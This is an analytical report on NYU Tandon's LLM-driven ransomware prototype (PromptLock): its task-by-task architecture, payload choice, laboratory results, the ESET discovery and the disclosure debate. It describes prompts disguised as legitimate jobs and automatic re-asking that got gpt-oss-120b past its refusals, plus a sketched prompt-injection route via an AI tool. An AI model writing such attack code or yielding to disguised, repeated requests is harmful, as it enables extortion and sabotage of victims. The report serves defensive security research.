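# NYU Tandon's "Ransomware 3.0" study and the PromptLock samples

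## What the NYU team built

Ransomware 3.0 is an experimental program that uses a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to answer written requests, to write and direct a ransomware attack while the attack is under way. Ransomware is malicious software that locks, steals or destroys a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment. Six researchers at the NYU Tandon School of Engineering in Brooklyn built the program in the summer of 2025: Md Raz, Meet Udeshi, P.V. Sai Charan, Prashanth Krishnamurthy, Farshad Khorrami and Ramesh Karri. They posted their paper on 28 August. *Ransomware 3.0* uses the name for both the prototype and the class of attack it represents.

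The Slovak security firm ESET (2025) gave the software its second name, PromptLock, after finding copies on VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus engines. NYU then acknowledged the code as its own, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*. Karri leads the project, and Raz, a doctoral student, is the paper's lead author. The US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and New York State's science and technology agency helped fund the work. The team worked quickly, starting in late July and finishing its evaluation in late August, according to Washington Square News (2025), NYU's student paper. OpenAI released the models that the team used only in August.

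### Ransomware before version 3.0

The "3.0" in the title comes from the paper's short history of ransomware. In that history, "Ransomware 1.0" begins with the AIDS Trojan of 1989, which encrypted a victim's files (scrambled them with a secret key) and charged for the key. Later 1.0 programs, such as CryptoLocker, used stronger encryption, and WannaCry could spread from machine to machine by itself. Victims with good backups could still refuse to pay.

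"Ransomware 2.0" removed that option. Gangs such as Maze and LockBit began to steal copies of files before encrypting the originals, then threaten to publish the copies, a practice known as double extortion. They also started renting their software and servers to other criminals for a subscription or a share of the profits. According to the paper, LockBit accounted for 44% of ransomware incidents worldwide in 2022.

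The step from 1.0 to 2.0 changed the threat and the business behind it. Version 3.0 refers to a change in where the attack code comes from. Criminals have normally written that code beforehand and shipped it inside every copy, so a security firm that has studied one copy can recognise the next. Raz and colleagues set out to show that a program could carry almost none of this code and have a language model write it anew on each run.

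The team tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, outside the maker's control, because commercial cloud services block requests connected with ransomware and suspend the accounts behind them. It chose two from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, with roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters (the numerical values set during training). Raz told CyberScoop that the project ran on open-source software, rented commodity hardware and "a couple of GPUs", the processors that do most of the computing for such models.

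### How the program works

The orchestrator, a small program written in Go, runs on the victim's machine. It carries a list of tasks, each consisting mainly of prompts, the written instructions it sends to the model on a separate server. The model returns a short script in Lua, a compact programming language, and the orchestrator runs the script directly in memory through a built-in interpreter. Using Lua kept the program to about 10 megabytes and let the same script run on different operating systems. An earlier attempt, which included the whole Go compiler, came to about 90 megabytes for each operating system.

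After each script runs, the orchestrator sends the log back to the model and asks whether the code worked. If it didn't, the model adds a correction, which goes into a new request, and the step repeats. For tasks that need no code, the model returns a judgement or prose, such as a list of the most important files. Each task's output becomes input for the next, so the whole sequence can run without a human operator. "Ransomware 3.0" calls this a "closed loop".

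The model receives only the current task, never the whole plan, and the team worded each task to resemble a legitimate job. Raz and colleagues say they used no jailbreaking, meaning prompts designed to get answers that a model's policy forbids. That description of their method is generous, since the innocent wording served the same purpose. The larger model still refused some requests.

The tasks fall into four phases:

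- **Reconnaissance.** One script reports the operating system, the user's name and the location of the user's files. Another lists everything in the user's home folder.
- **Leverage.** The model goes through that list and picks out files likely to be sensitive. A further script opens them and extracts their contents for use later on.
- **Launch.** Given a description of the machine and of the chosen files, the model selects a payload, the part of an attack that does the damage, and writes the code for it.
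- **Notify.** The model writes a ransom note from what the earlier phases gathered, often with the victim's name and a list of the affected files.

One of the three payloads encrypts files, another copies them to the attacker's server, and the third overwrites and deletes them. The team pairs theft with a personal computer, where exposing private papers hurts most. It pairs encryption with a company server, where the aim is money, and destruction with an industrial controller, where the aim is sabotage.

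Analysts who examined the uploaded samples describe the payloads differently from the paper. ESET thought the destructive function was unfinished, but the paper reports tests of all three payloads. About a year later, Dongaonkar's *AI Meets Ransomware*, an analysis for the security firm SonicWall, described a program that uploads valuable files and then erases them. In the paper, theft and destruction are separate options.

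### What people fixed and what the model supplied

The paper's subtitle calls the attack "self-composing". How accurate that is depends on how much of the attack existed before the model received its first request.

| Part of the attack | What the team fixed | What the model supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | The four phases and the tasks in each | Nothing |
| Instructions | Every prompt | Corrections after a failed script |
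| Targets | The search area and the kind of file to look for | The list of files |
| Type of damage | A menu of three payloads and guidelines for choosing | The choice |
| Encryption | The cipher, an outline of how it works, and the key | Working code |
| Theft of files | The server, the upload method and a fallback | A script to upload each file |
| Ransom note | The payment address and the possible types of machine | The text |

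The division of work is clearest in encryption. The team chose SPECK, a cipher made of a few simple operations, because smaller models could write it, and included pseudocode, a plain outline of the algorithm, in the prompt. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, a security company's analysis of a sample, traces the key to random numbers that the orchestrator generates. The model only has to turn the outline into Lua. Other prompts are detailed too. Seqrite, another security firm, found that the samples include directions for collecting basic facts about the machine on different operating systems.

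Stealing files depends even less on the model. If the model's upload script fails, the orchestrator switches to a routine the team wrote in Go, so it can upload files without any working generated code. This conflicts with the abstract's claim that the prototype needs to contain only natural-language prompts.

The choice of payload looks more like strategy, but it is hard to judge. The prompt gives the model three options and refers it to guidelines, which the paper's shortened version of the prompt omits. If the guidelines match types of machine to types of damage, the model only had to identify the type of machine.

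"Self-composing" is a fair description of the code. The scripts do not exist until the model writes them, and they differ each time, which makes the attack polymorphic, meaning that its code varies between runs or copies. It is also fair to say that the model chose the files itself, since nobody wrote a rule for every file name it might encounter. According to the abstract, the model also plans the attack, but the six researchers had already divided the campaign into small tasks and built that plan into the orchestrator. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam said in SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* that having a model run every part of a ransomware campaign is not difficult once the attacker has broken it into small tasks.

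The fixed parts also matter for defence. Raz and colleagues argue that a file full of plain-language instructions is harder to detect than one full of attack code. But in SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay*, a recorded conference talk, Alex Delamotte and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro observe that such malware contains its prompts and access keys, and they propose hunting for those.

### What the attacker must already have

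The paper's threat model, which defines what the attacker can and cannot do, assumes that the attacker has already broken in and put the orchestrator on the machine, and that the attacker gives up control from then on. The orchestrator runs with an ordinary user's permissions, and the machine can reach the model over a network.

The study leaves out much of a real attack, including how the infection happens, how an intruder gains higher permissions or spreads to other computers, how malware evades a machine's security tools, and how negotiation and payment work. The paper does sketch one way in, a seemingly harmless AI tool with malicious instructions hidden inside, but the NYU team did not test it. As a real case, the paper cites a malicious package that Kaspersky found aimed at users of Cursor, an AI-assisted programming tool, though that package contained conventional malware.

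"Ransomware 3.0" uses "full ransomware lifecycle" to mean the stretch between a successful break-in and the ransom note. The claim that no human takes part is accurate for that stretch, but it doesn't cover whether a model could get into a company's network or move around inside it. Udeshi told Washington Square News that the prototype was a laboratory demonstration and not something criminals could use. The team does call its design modular and says that adding exploits, or a way to persist on the machine, would bring it closer to real ransomware.

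### Where the model runs

Early news reports often wrongly placed the model on the victim's computer. The mistake goes back to ESET's announcement that PromptLock used the model "locally via the Ollama API". Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models. SecurityWeek concluded that it had to be running on the victim's system, and that few ordinary machines had the resources for it. PC Gamer inferred that the malware didn't need a constant internet connection.

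The team ran the two models on different hardware. The larger model, a file of about 65 gigabytes, ran on a server with two data-centre GPUs. The team carried out the experiments on another machine, connected to that server over a local network. The test victims, one of which was a Raspberry Pi (a computer the size of a bank card), had between 4 and 8 gigabytes of memory, so none could have held even the smaller model, whose file is about 14 gigabytes.

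Evidence from the samples supports this. Splunk found that the program contacts the model at an address written into its code, and judged the model too large to feasibly download to a victim's machine. When its analysts ran the model on a virtual machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, it replied late or not at all. ESET clarified to The Hacker News (2025) that PromptLock does not download the model and that an attacker could instead open a tunnel from the victim's network to a server elsewhere. SecurityWeek reported that ESET had seen the samples send requests to an address on the local network, which was probably left over from the laboratory's own network setup.

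The correction means that a victim does not need a powerful computer, so the range of possible targets is much wider than the early reports implied. But because the orchestrator has to connect to a model to get its code, a company could cut it off by controlling which AI services its machines can reach. The authors list such controls among the promising defences. This defence could fail if the victim's network already runs a model, which the paper suggests future malware could look for and use.

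### The claim to be first

Raz and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to demonstrate a closed-loop ransomware attack directed by an LLM, with payloads and extortion tailored to the victim and an evaluation of how the software behaves. Their claim to be first depends on all of these conditions, because several of the elements are older.

The idea of having a model write malicious code during an attack dates back at least to March 2023, when the security company HYAS (2023) released BlackMamba. This harmless-looking program obtained a keylogger (software that records what a person types) from a language model as it ran. The keylogger's code changed from run to run, and Dark Reading's *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023) reported that it could evade current automated detection. The NYU paper acknowledges BlackMamba but sets it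 aside because it lacks a performance evaluation. A better reason to distinguish the two is that BlackMamba generated one malicious function, whereas Ransomware 3.0 links several and uses the results of each to shape the next. The paper also cites Yamin and colleagues, who produced working ransomware by combining models with and without safety restrictions, but without selecting payloads during the attack.

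A closer rival, MalTerminal, became widely known only after the paper was out. In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) described it as a Windows program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate ransomware code on demand. It relies on an API endpoint that OpenAI retired in early November 2023, so its author probably wrote it before then. Researchers found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack. However, MalTerminal needs a person to choose the type of attack before it sends a request to the model, according to eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory*.

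The narrow claim therefore holds, because none of these predecessors ran the whole sequence from survey to ransom note without an operator. ESET's broader claim that its samples were the first known AI-powered ransomware is weaker, since MalTerminal is probably almost two years older. In July 2026, *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a similar first for JadePuffer, this time for an attack campaign.

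## What the laboratory tests measured

Raz and colleagues ran the prototype dozens of times in August 2025 and counted how often each task succeeded, how many sensitive files the model found and how often it refused a request. The results apply to two 2025 models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and newer models would probably score differently.

### The machines and the files

The team attacked three kinds of machine. A Windows 10 virtual machine represented a personal computer, an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine represented a company server, and a Raspberry Pi represented an industrial controller. For each machine, the researchers assembled ten sets of 200 to 500 files. Most of the files were harmless, such as manuals, research documents and a picture of a cat. Every set also contained ten sensitive files, drawn at random from a pool for that type of machine. The PC had tax returns and exported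 passwords, the server had access keys and staff records, and the controller had firmware and safety settings.

Many of the planted files had obvious names, such as "iCloud_Passwords_Export.csv". The model chose its targets from a list of file names and locations before opening any of them, so these names made the choice easier. On a real computer, an important document might have an uninformative name, such as "scan0042.pdf".

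The paper reports 30 runs in total, ten on each machine. But it also gives separate success rates for the two models, such as 70% and 90%, which would be impossible with only five runs per model on each machine. Each model must have had ten runs on each machine, making 60 runs across both models, presumably with both using the same 30 sets of files. Each task's success rate is therefore based on about ten attempts, and a single failure changes it by ten percentage points.

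### Finding the sensitive files

Both models wrote scripts that listed nearly everything in the user's home folder. Picking out the sensitive files was harder, especially on the controller.

| Measure | Model | PC | Server | Controller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files listed | 20b | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| | 120b | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Planted sensitive files identified | 20b | 78% | 72% | 38% | 63% |
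| | 120b | 83% | 78% | 48% | 69% |
| Chosen files on which the payload worked | 20b | 86% | 90% | 93% | 90% |
| | 120b | 91% | 98% | 100% | 96% |

Raz and colleagues suggest that the models did worse on the controller because its important files were not obviously private. A configuration file can be essential to a factory without containing anything personal, and a model may have to read the file to recognise its importance.

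The identification rate covers only the ten planted files. The paper gives no rate for harmless files that the model wrongly selected, so a model that marked every file as sensitive would have scored 100%. This omission matters because the paper argues that touching so few files makes the ransomware hard to notice. The model probably did select some harmless files, since the paper explains that its payload measure covers everything the model selected, not just the planted files.

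The product of the second and third measures roughly estimates how much of the planted material an attack reached. It is about 57% for the smaller model and 66% for the larger one. On the controller, it is 35% and 48% respectively. These estimates assume that the payload worked equally well on planted files and on any others the model had chosen.

The paper's success rates for the "target" task contradict its identification rates. The paper defines success on this task as finding all ten planted files and reports that the 120b model succeeded in 100% of its controller runs, yet the model found an average of 48% of the planted files there. The same contradiction appears in the 120b model's results on the other two machines and the smaller model's result on the controller. The team may have counted a run as successful whenever the model returned a usable list. In any case, the identification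 rates are the better guide to how well the models chose files.

Press reports overstated the models' accuracy. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reported that the models correctly flagged 63% to 96% of sensitive files, depending on the type of system, and Washington Square News gave the same range. The 63% is the smaller model's average for identifying sensitive files, but the 96% is the larger model's average for carrying out the payload on files it had already chosen. Both are averages over all three machines, so the range doesn't describe differences between systems. The correct range for identification is 38% to 83%.

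### Choosing and carrying out the payload

In every run, the models chose the payload that the team had paired with the machine, though in one server run the 20b model chose theft as well as encryption.

This near-perfect record is weak evidence of judgement, because the guidelines in the prompt may have determined the choice. The researchers also did not test an ambiguous case, such as a home computer also used to run a business.

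The payloads worked in most runs. According to the paper's text, theft succeeded in 65% of runs, encryption in 85% and destruction in 95%. The paper's table supports the last two figures, but for theft it shows 70% for the larger model and 50% for the smaller one, an average of 60%. The team may have added the one successful theft from the server to the total without counting the extra attempt. Theft was the least reliable payload on either figure. Some scripts failed to read or transfer some of the files.

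The 20b model's encryption scripts ran successfully in eight cases, but only one implemented the SPECK cipher correctly. The other seven had small errors, such as putting bytes in the wrong order. The 120b model implemented the cipher correctly every time.

A faulty script still scrambles the files, so the victim loses access to them. Even if the victim pays, an ordinary SPECK decryption program would not restore them. Raz and colleagues say that an attacker could adapt the decryption program to most of these errors, but that in rare cases the encryption might be weak or the files unrecoverable. A criminal using the smaller model might therefore need a different fix for each victim. Raz and colleagues conclude that encryption requires a model of the larger size.

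### Refusals

The larger model was better at most tasks but refused more often. When the program prompted it for code to read out the contents of the chosen files, it refused 68% of requests on the PC, 69% on the controller and 86% on the server. The smaller model never refused. As a result, the reading task succeeded in 90% to 100% of the smaller model's runs and 10% to 40% of the larger model's.

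The 120b model also refused 12% of requests to destroy files and up to 20% of requests for a ransom note. The orchestrator automatically asked again after each refusal, and the model eventually complied every time, even though its earlier refusal was part of the conversation.

The team says it used no jailbreaking, but it worded each task to look legitimate. The refusal rates therefore show how often the two models refused disguised requests. The team did not measure how often the models would refuse a plain request for ransomware.

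### One attack from start to finish

The team recorded one run in detail, with the 120b model attacking the company server. They used a sandbox, an isolated system for running malware safely, that several of the researchers had built. *An Orchestrated Sandbox for Side-Channel Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems Malware* (Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the sandbox simultaneously records network traffic, disk activity, system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) and hardware counters, which track the processor's work.

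About 15 seconds into the run, the program collected basic facts about the machine, and at 27 seconds it went through the files. The model then identified nine of the ten planted files. Between 43 and 55 seconds, the program repeatedly prompted the model for a script to read them, and the model refused each time. Its logged reasoning described the request as an attempt to extract private data.

The refusals did not stop the attack. The program already had the list of file names, and the model went on to choose encryption. Its script began encrypting the files at about 75 seconds and encrypted all nine. The model then wrote a ransom note but could not personalise it without the files' contents.

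That last detail conflicts with the paper's general claim that both models consistently wrote personalised notes. The 120b model failed at the reading task in most of its runs, so many of its other notes must also have lacked details from inside the files, though it could still use the victim's name and the file names. The team judged the notes qualitatively and gave every run a pass. The paper's sample note, which the smaller model wrote for the owner of the PC, falsely states that the program has stolen and encrypted the files. The paper reports only theft on that machine. The false threat might still frighten someone into paying, but the paper describes the notes as accurate accounts of the attack, and this one is not accurate.

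### How much the code changes

Raz and colleagues report that no two scripts were identical, even when the prompt and the machine were the same. Raz told CyberScoop that the program produces "completely different code each time". The researchers conclude that this variation undermines signature-based detection, which recognises malicious software by matching it to known code or files.

The variation is not surprising, because the team ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves a good deal of randomness in the output. The paper prints parts of three encryption scripts, which organise the code and convert the data differently but carry out the same cipher. Scripts that differ in many places can still share a line that a scanner could look for. The paper reports no test for such shared lines, and outsiders cannot easily check because the team has withheld the scripts and the requests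 that produced them.

Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) later tested this with a different model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*. They had it write 200 Lua programs that find, encrypt and upload files, and for half of them they told it to avoid its earlier solutions. On a scale where 0 means identical structure, the encryption modules differed from each other by an average of 0.38, and by 0.43 when the model was told to vary them. Yet one to three short code sequences were enough to recognise every version of any given module. The modules had to work together, so the model kept the same function and file names wherever one module connected to another.

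The NYU scripts probably have similar fixed points, since the prompts specify details such as the name of the file that lists the targets. But the later study has limits. Hortea and colleagues chose their signatures from the same programs they tested them on, so their results are weak evidence of how well the signatures would catch new ones. They also assumed that the defender could see the code, but the NYU prototype runs its scripts in memory, where a scanner that only checks files on disk would miss them. And a model that wrote the whole attack as one program would have no connections between modules to preserve.

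Anton Cherepanov, the ESET researcher who found the PromptLock samples, said in a company interview that the scripts may vary but the program that requests them stays the same, and that security software can flag that program. ESET has its own detection names for the Windows and Linux samples. Cherepanov did not consider PromptLock a serious threat in its current form.

"Ransomware 3.0" states that the "binary footprint" is different every time, but the orchestrator is the same file on every run. Once a security company has a copy, defenders can match the orchestrator even though they can't match the payload the model writes. A criminal who wrote a new orchestrator would start with a file that no scanner had on record, as writers of conventional malware already do.

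### How visible the attack was

Raz and colleagues also argue that their ransomware leaves little trace while it runs. Conventional ransomware often encrypts large numbers of files quickly, which causes heavy disk and processor use. In the monitored run, activity was low for most of the attack, and network traffic stayed below 30 kilobytes per second. The largest spike came when the victim's machine had little work to do, and the researchers attributed it to an unrelated background process.

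The evidence for this claim is one run that encrypted nine files. "Ransomware 3.0" attributes the small footprint to the model's choice of only valuable files, but a conventional program with a list of the same nine files might have left an equally small one, and the paper does not include that comparison. It also doesn't test the prototype against software that watches for suspicious behaviour, so it cannot show that the attack would, in its words, "proceed unnoticed".

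The recordings were also incomplete. The system-call plot covers only the 15 most frequent calls and shows no writes to files, although the program had just overwritten nine files. Udeshi and colleagues acknowledge that the sandbox measures the hardware counters from outside the virtual machine, which is less accurate than measuring them inside it. These limitations may explain some of the low activity recorded.

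The same laboratory later published three more monitored runs, this time with the 20b model, in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave a program of the same design a server with 288 files. With no defence in place, the program chose ten files, encrypted its targets and wrote a ransom note in about 177 seconds. It contacted the model 17 times and needed three attempts to get the encryption right.

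In the other two runs, the team planted documents with hidden identifiers in their text and put a filter between the program and the model. When the program sent the contents of a marked document to the model for analysis, the filter recognised the identifier and cut off the connection. This happened after 63 seconds in one run and 113 in the other, and both attacks ended before encrypting anything.

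These runs show that an attack can be hard to notice on the victim's machine but still detectable from its requests to the model. But the defence works only if whoever runs the model installs the filter, and a criminal running an open-weight model on a private server would have no reason to. The program must also send out the contents of files. In the 2025 monitored run, the model refused to write the script for reading files, so this kind of filter would probably have found nothing, and the encryption still went ahead.

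### Results from later models

The NYU team's success rates are already out of date. In August 2025, the 20b model usually got the SPECK cipher wrong. In the 2026 study of code variation, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a working encryption module for all 200 programs, and the researchers confirmed that the files could be decrypted. The comparison is loose, because Claude could choose its own cipher and a second copy of the model tested its work. Claude is also a commercial model, and the researchers had to work around its safeguards.

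Much smaller models can now do some of the simpler tasks. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters to see whether malware could carry its own model instead of contacting a server. With the best instructions, the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, never needed more than five attempts to produce a working Lua script for listing files.

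Better instructions seem to explain much of that result. In an earlier study by the same four researchers, the same model completed a comparable task in 5.1% of 2,480 attempts. It did far better when the researchers described the task as an algorithm and included examples, which fits the division of labour in the NYU prototype. Hortea and colleagues still consider these small models too demanding for widespread use inside malware. They did not test the models on choosing sensitive files or writing ransom notes.

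## The VirusTotal upload and the mistaken alarm

Three days before the NYU team published its paper, copies of the prototype appeared on VirusTotal, and ESET publicly reported them without knowing who had written them. The episode was an unplanned test of how outsiders would judge the program, and it raised doubts about whether the team had released something it said it was withholding.

### Aims and recommended defences

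Udeshi told Washington Square News that the research was meant to alert the security community to a new class of threat. In their ethics statement, Raz and colleagues say they wanted to contribute to countermeasures before anyone used the technique in real attacks. NYU describes the study as a warning to defenders in *Cybersecurity News and Insights*, its list of announcements.

The paper recommends monitoring access to sensitive files, planting decoy files that raise an alarm, controlling outgoing connections to AI services, and training models to detect abuse better. The team tested none of these in the 2025 study, though in later work with marked documents, its laboratory combined decoys with a filter on traffic to the model.

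Monitoring sensitive files makes sense against an attacker that touches only a few of them, but someone has to decide in advance which files count as sensitive.

The laboratory results roughly suggest how well decoys might work, because the ten sensitive files planted in each set were in effect decoys with attractive names. The smaller model picked 78% of them on the PC and 38% on the controller. If it chose each file independently, it would pick at least one of three such decoys about 99% of the time on the PC and 76% on the controller.

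However, the alarm might come late. Raz and colleagues expect decoys to expose an attacker during reconnaissance, but their own program only lists file names at that stage, which would not trigger an alarm that goes off when a file is opened. In the recorded server attack, the model refused to write code for reading files, so the program probably opened none of its targets until encryption began.

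The advice for outgoing connections is to allow only trusted AI providers and to inspect the traffic. Blocking well-known AI services is not enough, because a connection to an attacker's private server looks like encrypted web traffic to an unfamiliar address. A company would have to block every destination it had not approved. That is practical for an industrial controller, which has little reason to contact the internet, but much harder for an office PC.

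Better abuse detection in models would probably help least against this design, because the maker of an open-weight model cannot update copies people have already downloaded, and an attacker can choose whichever model refuses least.

### What the team withheld

Raz told CyberScoop that the team had withheld many materials from its evaluation, including generated scripts, requests to the model and recordings of the program's behaviour, because attackers might use them. The paper's disclosure statement, which does not mention VirusTotal, says that the team never deployed the generated material outside controlled test environments and that "no usable ransomware samples were released".

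The upload partly undid this caution because the orchestrator contains its prompts as fixed text, though the generated scripts stayed private. Cherepanov said in his interview with ESET that the company had extracted the prompts from the file. CyberScoop's first report on the samples, *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks*, describes prompt screenshots that ESET had supplied.

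### From upload to correction

ESET told The Hacker News that someone in the United States had uploaded the samples on 25 August 2025. Raz later said the team had uploaded them during final testing. Cherepanov, who checks new VirusTotal uploads daily for threats that antivirus engines have missed, found the files almost at once. CyberScoop's first report dates the discovery to 25 August, while Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025) dates it to the morning of 26 August. The time difference may explain the discrepancy, since early morning in Slovakia is the previous evening in New York.

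ESET announced the discovery on 26 August and issued a press release the next day. It listed seven samples, four for Linux and three for Windows. The NYU paper and the university's announcement followed on 28 August, earlier than the team had planned, because of the publicity. On 3 September, ESET (2025) added a note to its original post saying that the NYU researchers had contacted it and that their prototype "closely resembles" the PromptLock samples. The Hacker News corrected its story the same day.

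In NYU Tandon's shorter account, *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned "two days later" that it had found a research prototype. Two days after the announcement was 28 August, when the paper came out, so NYU may be using the publication date. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) places the team's contact with ESET in the following week, which fits better with the correction to ESET's post on 3 September, eight days after the announcement.

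### What ESET said and what others reported

The correction changed ESET's account of where the samples came from, but hardly changed its description of them. The original post had already said that nobody had seen PromptLock in an actual attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. On X, the company acknowledged the signs of this but said it had a responsibility to inform the security community anyway. Cherepanov told CyberScoop that ESET had seen no evidence of criminals using PromptLock in the telemetry that its products send back from customers' machines.

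Cherepanov also saw some sophistication and novelty in PromptLock but did not consider it a serious threat yet. He gave this assessment both in ESET's interview and in The Stack's *AI ransomware discovery not a cause for concern... yet*, published in the week of the announcement.

Headline writers were less careful. TechRadar's headline, *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted*, also promised reasons "why we should all be worried", though the article called PromptLock a proof of concept. The subtitle of Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* said hackers had found a practical use for local AI models. CyberScoop's first report opened by saying that ESET claimed to have found AI-powered ransomware "in the wild", a phrase security specialists normally reserve for software used against real victims, but later in the article it reported that ESET had seen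 no such use.

ESET helped create the alarm. In its press release, ESET (2025) called the threat "very real", spoke of a potential turning point, and said that "early variants" had already surfaced, which makes PromptLock sound like a criminal project under development. ESET sells ransomware protection, so it had a commercial interest in the attention that a first discovery brings.

Later accounts exaggerated ESET's mistake. iTnews reported that ESET had assessed the files as functional ransomware from malicious actors. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says that security analysts mistook the program for real malware. ESET's August statements do not support the iTnews version. The company did not know who had written the program, and some of its language implied a criminal author, but its original post explicitly left the intent open.

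### Clues in the samples

The samples contained good evidence that their author did not expect to make money. The address for ransom payments appeared to be one linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, so a criminal using it would have sent the victims' money to someone else. The samples were also set to reach their model at an address on a local network, which made little sense for an attack on strangers.

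ESET treated an apparently unfinished destroy function as another clue. It wrote in its original post that the function appeared not to exist yet, but in its press release that the function was already in the code but inactive. The Stack reported that the malware could destroy data, as it did in the NYU tests.

The team may have uploaded an earlier version, or one with the data-erasing payload switched off. The analysts could also have missed the payload because the model writes that code during the attack, so it wouldn't appear in the file. However, the same is true of encryption and most of the theft, and ESET recognised both from the prompts. A difference between versions therefore seems the likelier explanation, though neither ESET nor NYU has publicly settled the matter. If so, the missing payload was weaker evidence than it looked, and ESET's conclusion was right mainly because of the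 other clues.

### Criticism of the upload

The simplest complaint is that the researchers uploaded the prototype "without clearly marking its academic origins", as iTnews put it. They could have identified it in a comment, since VirusTotal's *How it works* says that users can comment on files, or put a notice inside the program. A criminal could write a false notice, but contact details at a university would have given ESET something to check before its announcement.

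A second complaint is that uploading a file to VirusTotal distributes it. The service shares scan results with the companies whose engines examine the file, and it may share the file itself with paying customers. Antivirus partners and qualified customers can search the collection and obtain harmful samples for study. VirusTotal's *Terms of Service* (2021) state that the service immediately shares each sample with its partners and generally does not remove samples afterwards, and they ask users to upload only what they wish to share publicly.

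Those terms also forbid using the service to test antivirus scanners. Another clause forbids uses that could infringe the rights or interests of others, and gives proving or disproving a concept as an example. It is unclear whether the NYU upload broke either rule. That would depend on why the team uploaded the file and whether the upload infringed anyone's interests, and Raz has said only that the upload was part of testing. The terms may not have applied in August 2025, because they date from January 2021 and similar wording now appears in VirusTotal's *Historic Terms of Service*.

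The team could not simply have used VirusTotal's confidential option instead. VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* describes a service that does not share files with third parties and usually deletes them after 24 hours. But the service requires a licence and, according to VirusTotal's *Information about private files*, does not run antivirus engines on the files. To find out whether antivirus products would flag the prototype, the researchers would have had to install some on an isolated machine, which is slower but keeps the file in the laboratory.

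Few people seem to have made these complaints in public, and no named security researcher appears to have criticised the upload itself. The sharpest remark is from an anonymous reader who, in a comment under Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*, dismisses the study as "clickbait security research". The reader argues that most security failures come from careless implementation and that papers of this kind distract from them. This objection is to the research and would apply even if the file had never been uploaded. The stronger case against the upload rests on VirusTotal's documentation and the team's disclosure statement.

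### How NYU and ESET replied

NYU's main defence is that the prototype is "non-functional outside of the contained lab environment", as Slashdot quotes the university's announcement. NYU Tandon repeats the point without explaining why. The program probably fails elsewhere because it looks for its model at a local network address. On another network, it would normally find no model there and could not obtain its attack code.

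An unaltered copy would also be of little use for extortion. The payment would go to the Nakamoto address, and the program encrypts its keys with a public key for which presumably only the NYU team held the private key. These obstacles would stop someone who just ran the downloaded file, but would matter less to a competent programmer, who could change the program or write a new one from the published design.

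The disclosure statement is therefore defensible if "usable" means ready for a criminal to run, but it is misleading because it doesn't mention the upload. Anyone who read it on 28 August would have assumed that the prototype was still in the laboratory, when VirusTotal already had several copies with the prompts inside.

There is no sign that the upload hurt anyone. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in its AI incidents monitor, classes the episode as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because the threat was credible but no harm had occurred.

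Raz told CyberScoop that the upload was "definitely a stroke of luck", since people had begun to discuss the technique and defences against it. He added that coverage had become widespread because the program was described as in the wild. Some useful work did follow. Splunk, for example, used the sample to draw lessons for defenders and correctly identified it as part of an academic study. But Raz credited part of the benefit to a false report, and such reports are hard to withdraw. In November 2025, almost three months after ESET's correction, O'Flaherty (2025), in *AI Autopsy*, quoted Martin Kraemer of the security-training company KnowBe4 describing PromptLock as malware "in the development and testing phase". Kraemer attributed that description to Google's researchers.

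In the note of 3 September, ESET said that the NYU team's account supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. It added that its findings "remain valid", including its claim to have found the first known AI-powered ransomware. The point about the proof of concept is fair, but the claim to be first is weaker because MalTerminal is probably older.

### What the antivirus scanners found

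Raz told CyberScoop that the file initially evaded every major antivirus vendor. VirusTotal uses over 70 scanners, and by late November 2025, according to Kraemer, more than a third of the leading ones detected the file.

The first result is hard to interpret without a comparison. The file was new, and a newly written conventional program might also have passed. The scans are also weak evidence of whether security software would have stopped the attack once the program began encrypting files.

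Kraemer took the later figure as evidence that PromptLock was easy to detect and would have "limited to no impact" on defenders. That reading is generous, because ESET had published identifying details in August, and three months later most of the scanners may still have been missing one of the year's most widely discussed malware samples. Some vendors may have decided that an academic prototype did not deserve a detection rule. The figure also covers only these files.

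Cherepanov did better than the scanners, identifying the program within about a day of its arrival. His success shows the value of having people examine files that automated tools have passed. It is weaker evidence of how quickly anyone would find a criminal's version, because the NYU team had uploaded its file to VirusTotal, where he looks every day. A criminal has good reason to avoid VirusTotal, and the first copy to reach an analyst might come from a victim.

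### Did the prototype fool the experts?

Raz told The Hacker News that the alarm, though mistaken, showed that such systems were "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts" into thinking they were the work of criminal groups.

ESET's analysts were right on the most important point, since they doubted from the start that the program was ready for use. They were also right that it was technically malware, because it contained instructions for stealing files, encrypting them and demanding money. They did not know who had written it because the team had left its name out. The program's crudeness did not rule out a criminal origin, since criminals use many crude programs.

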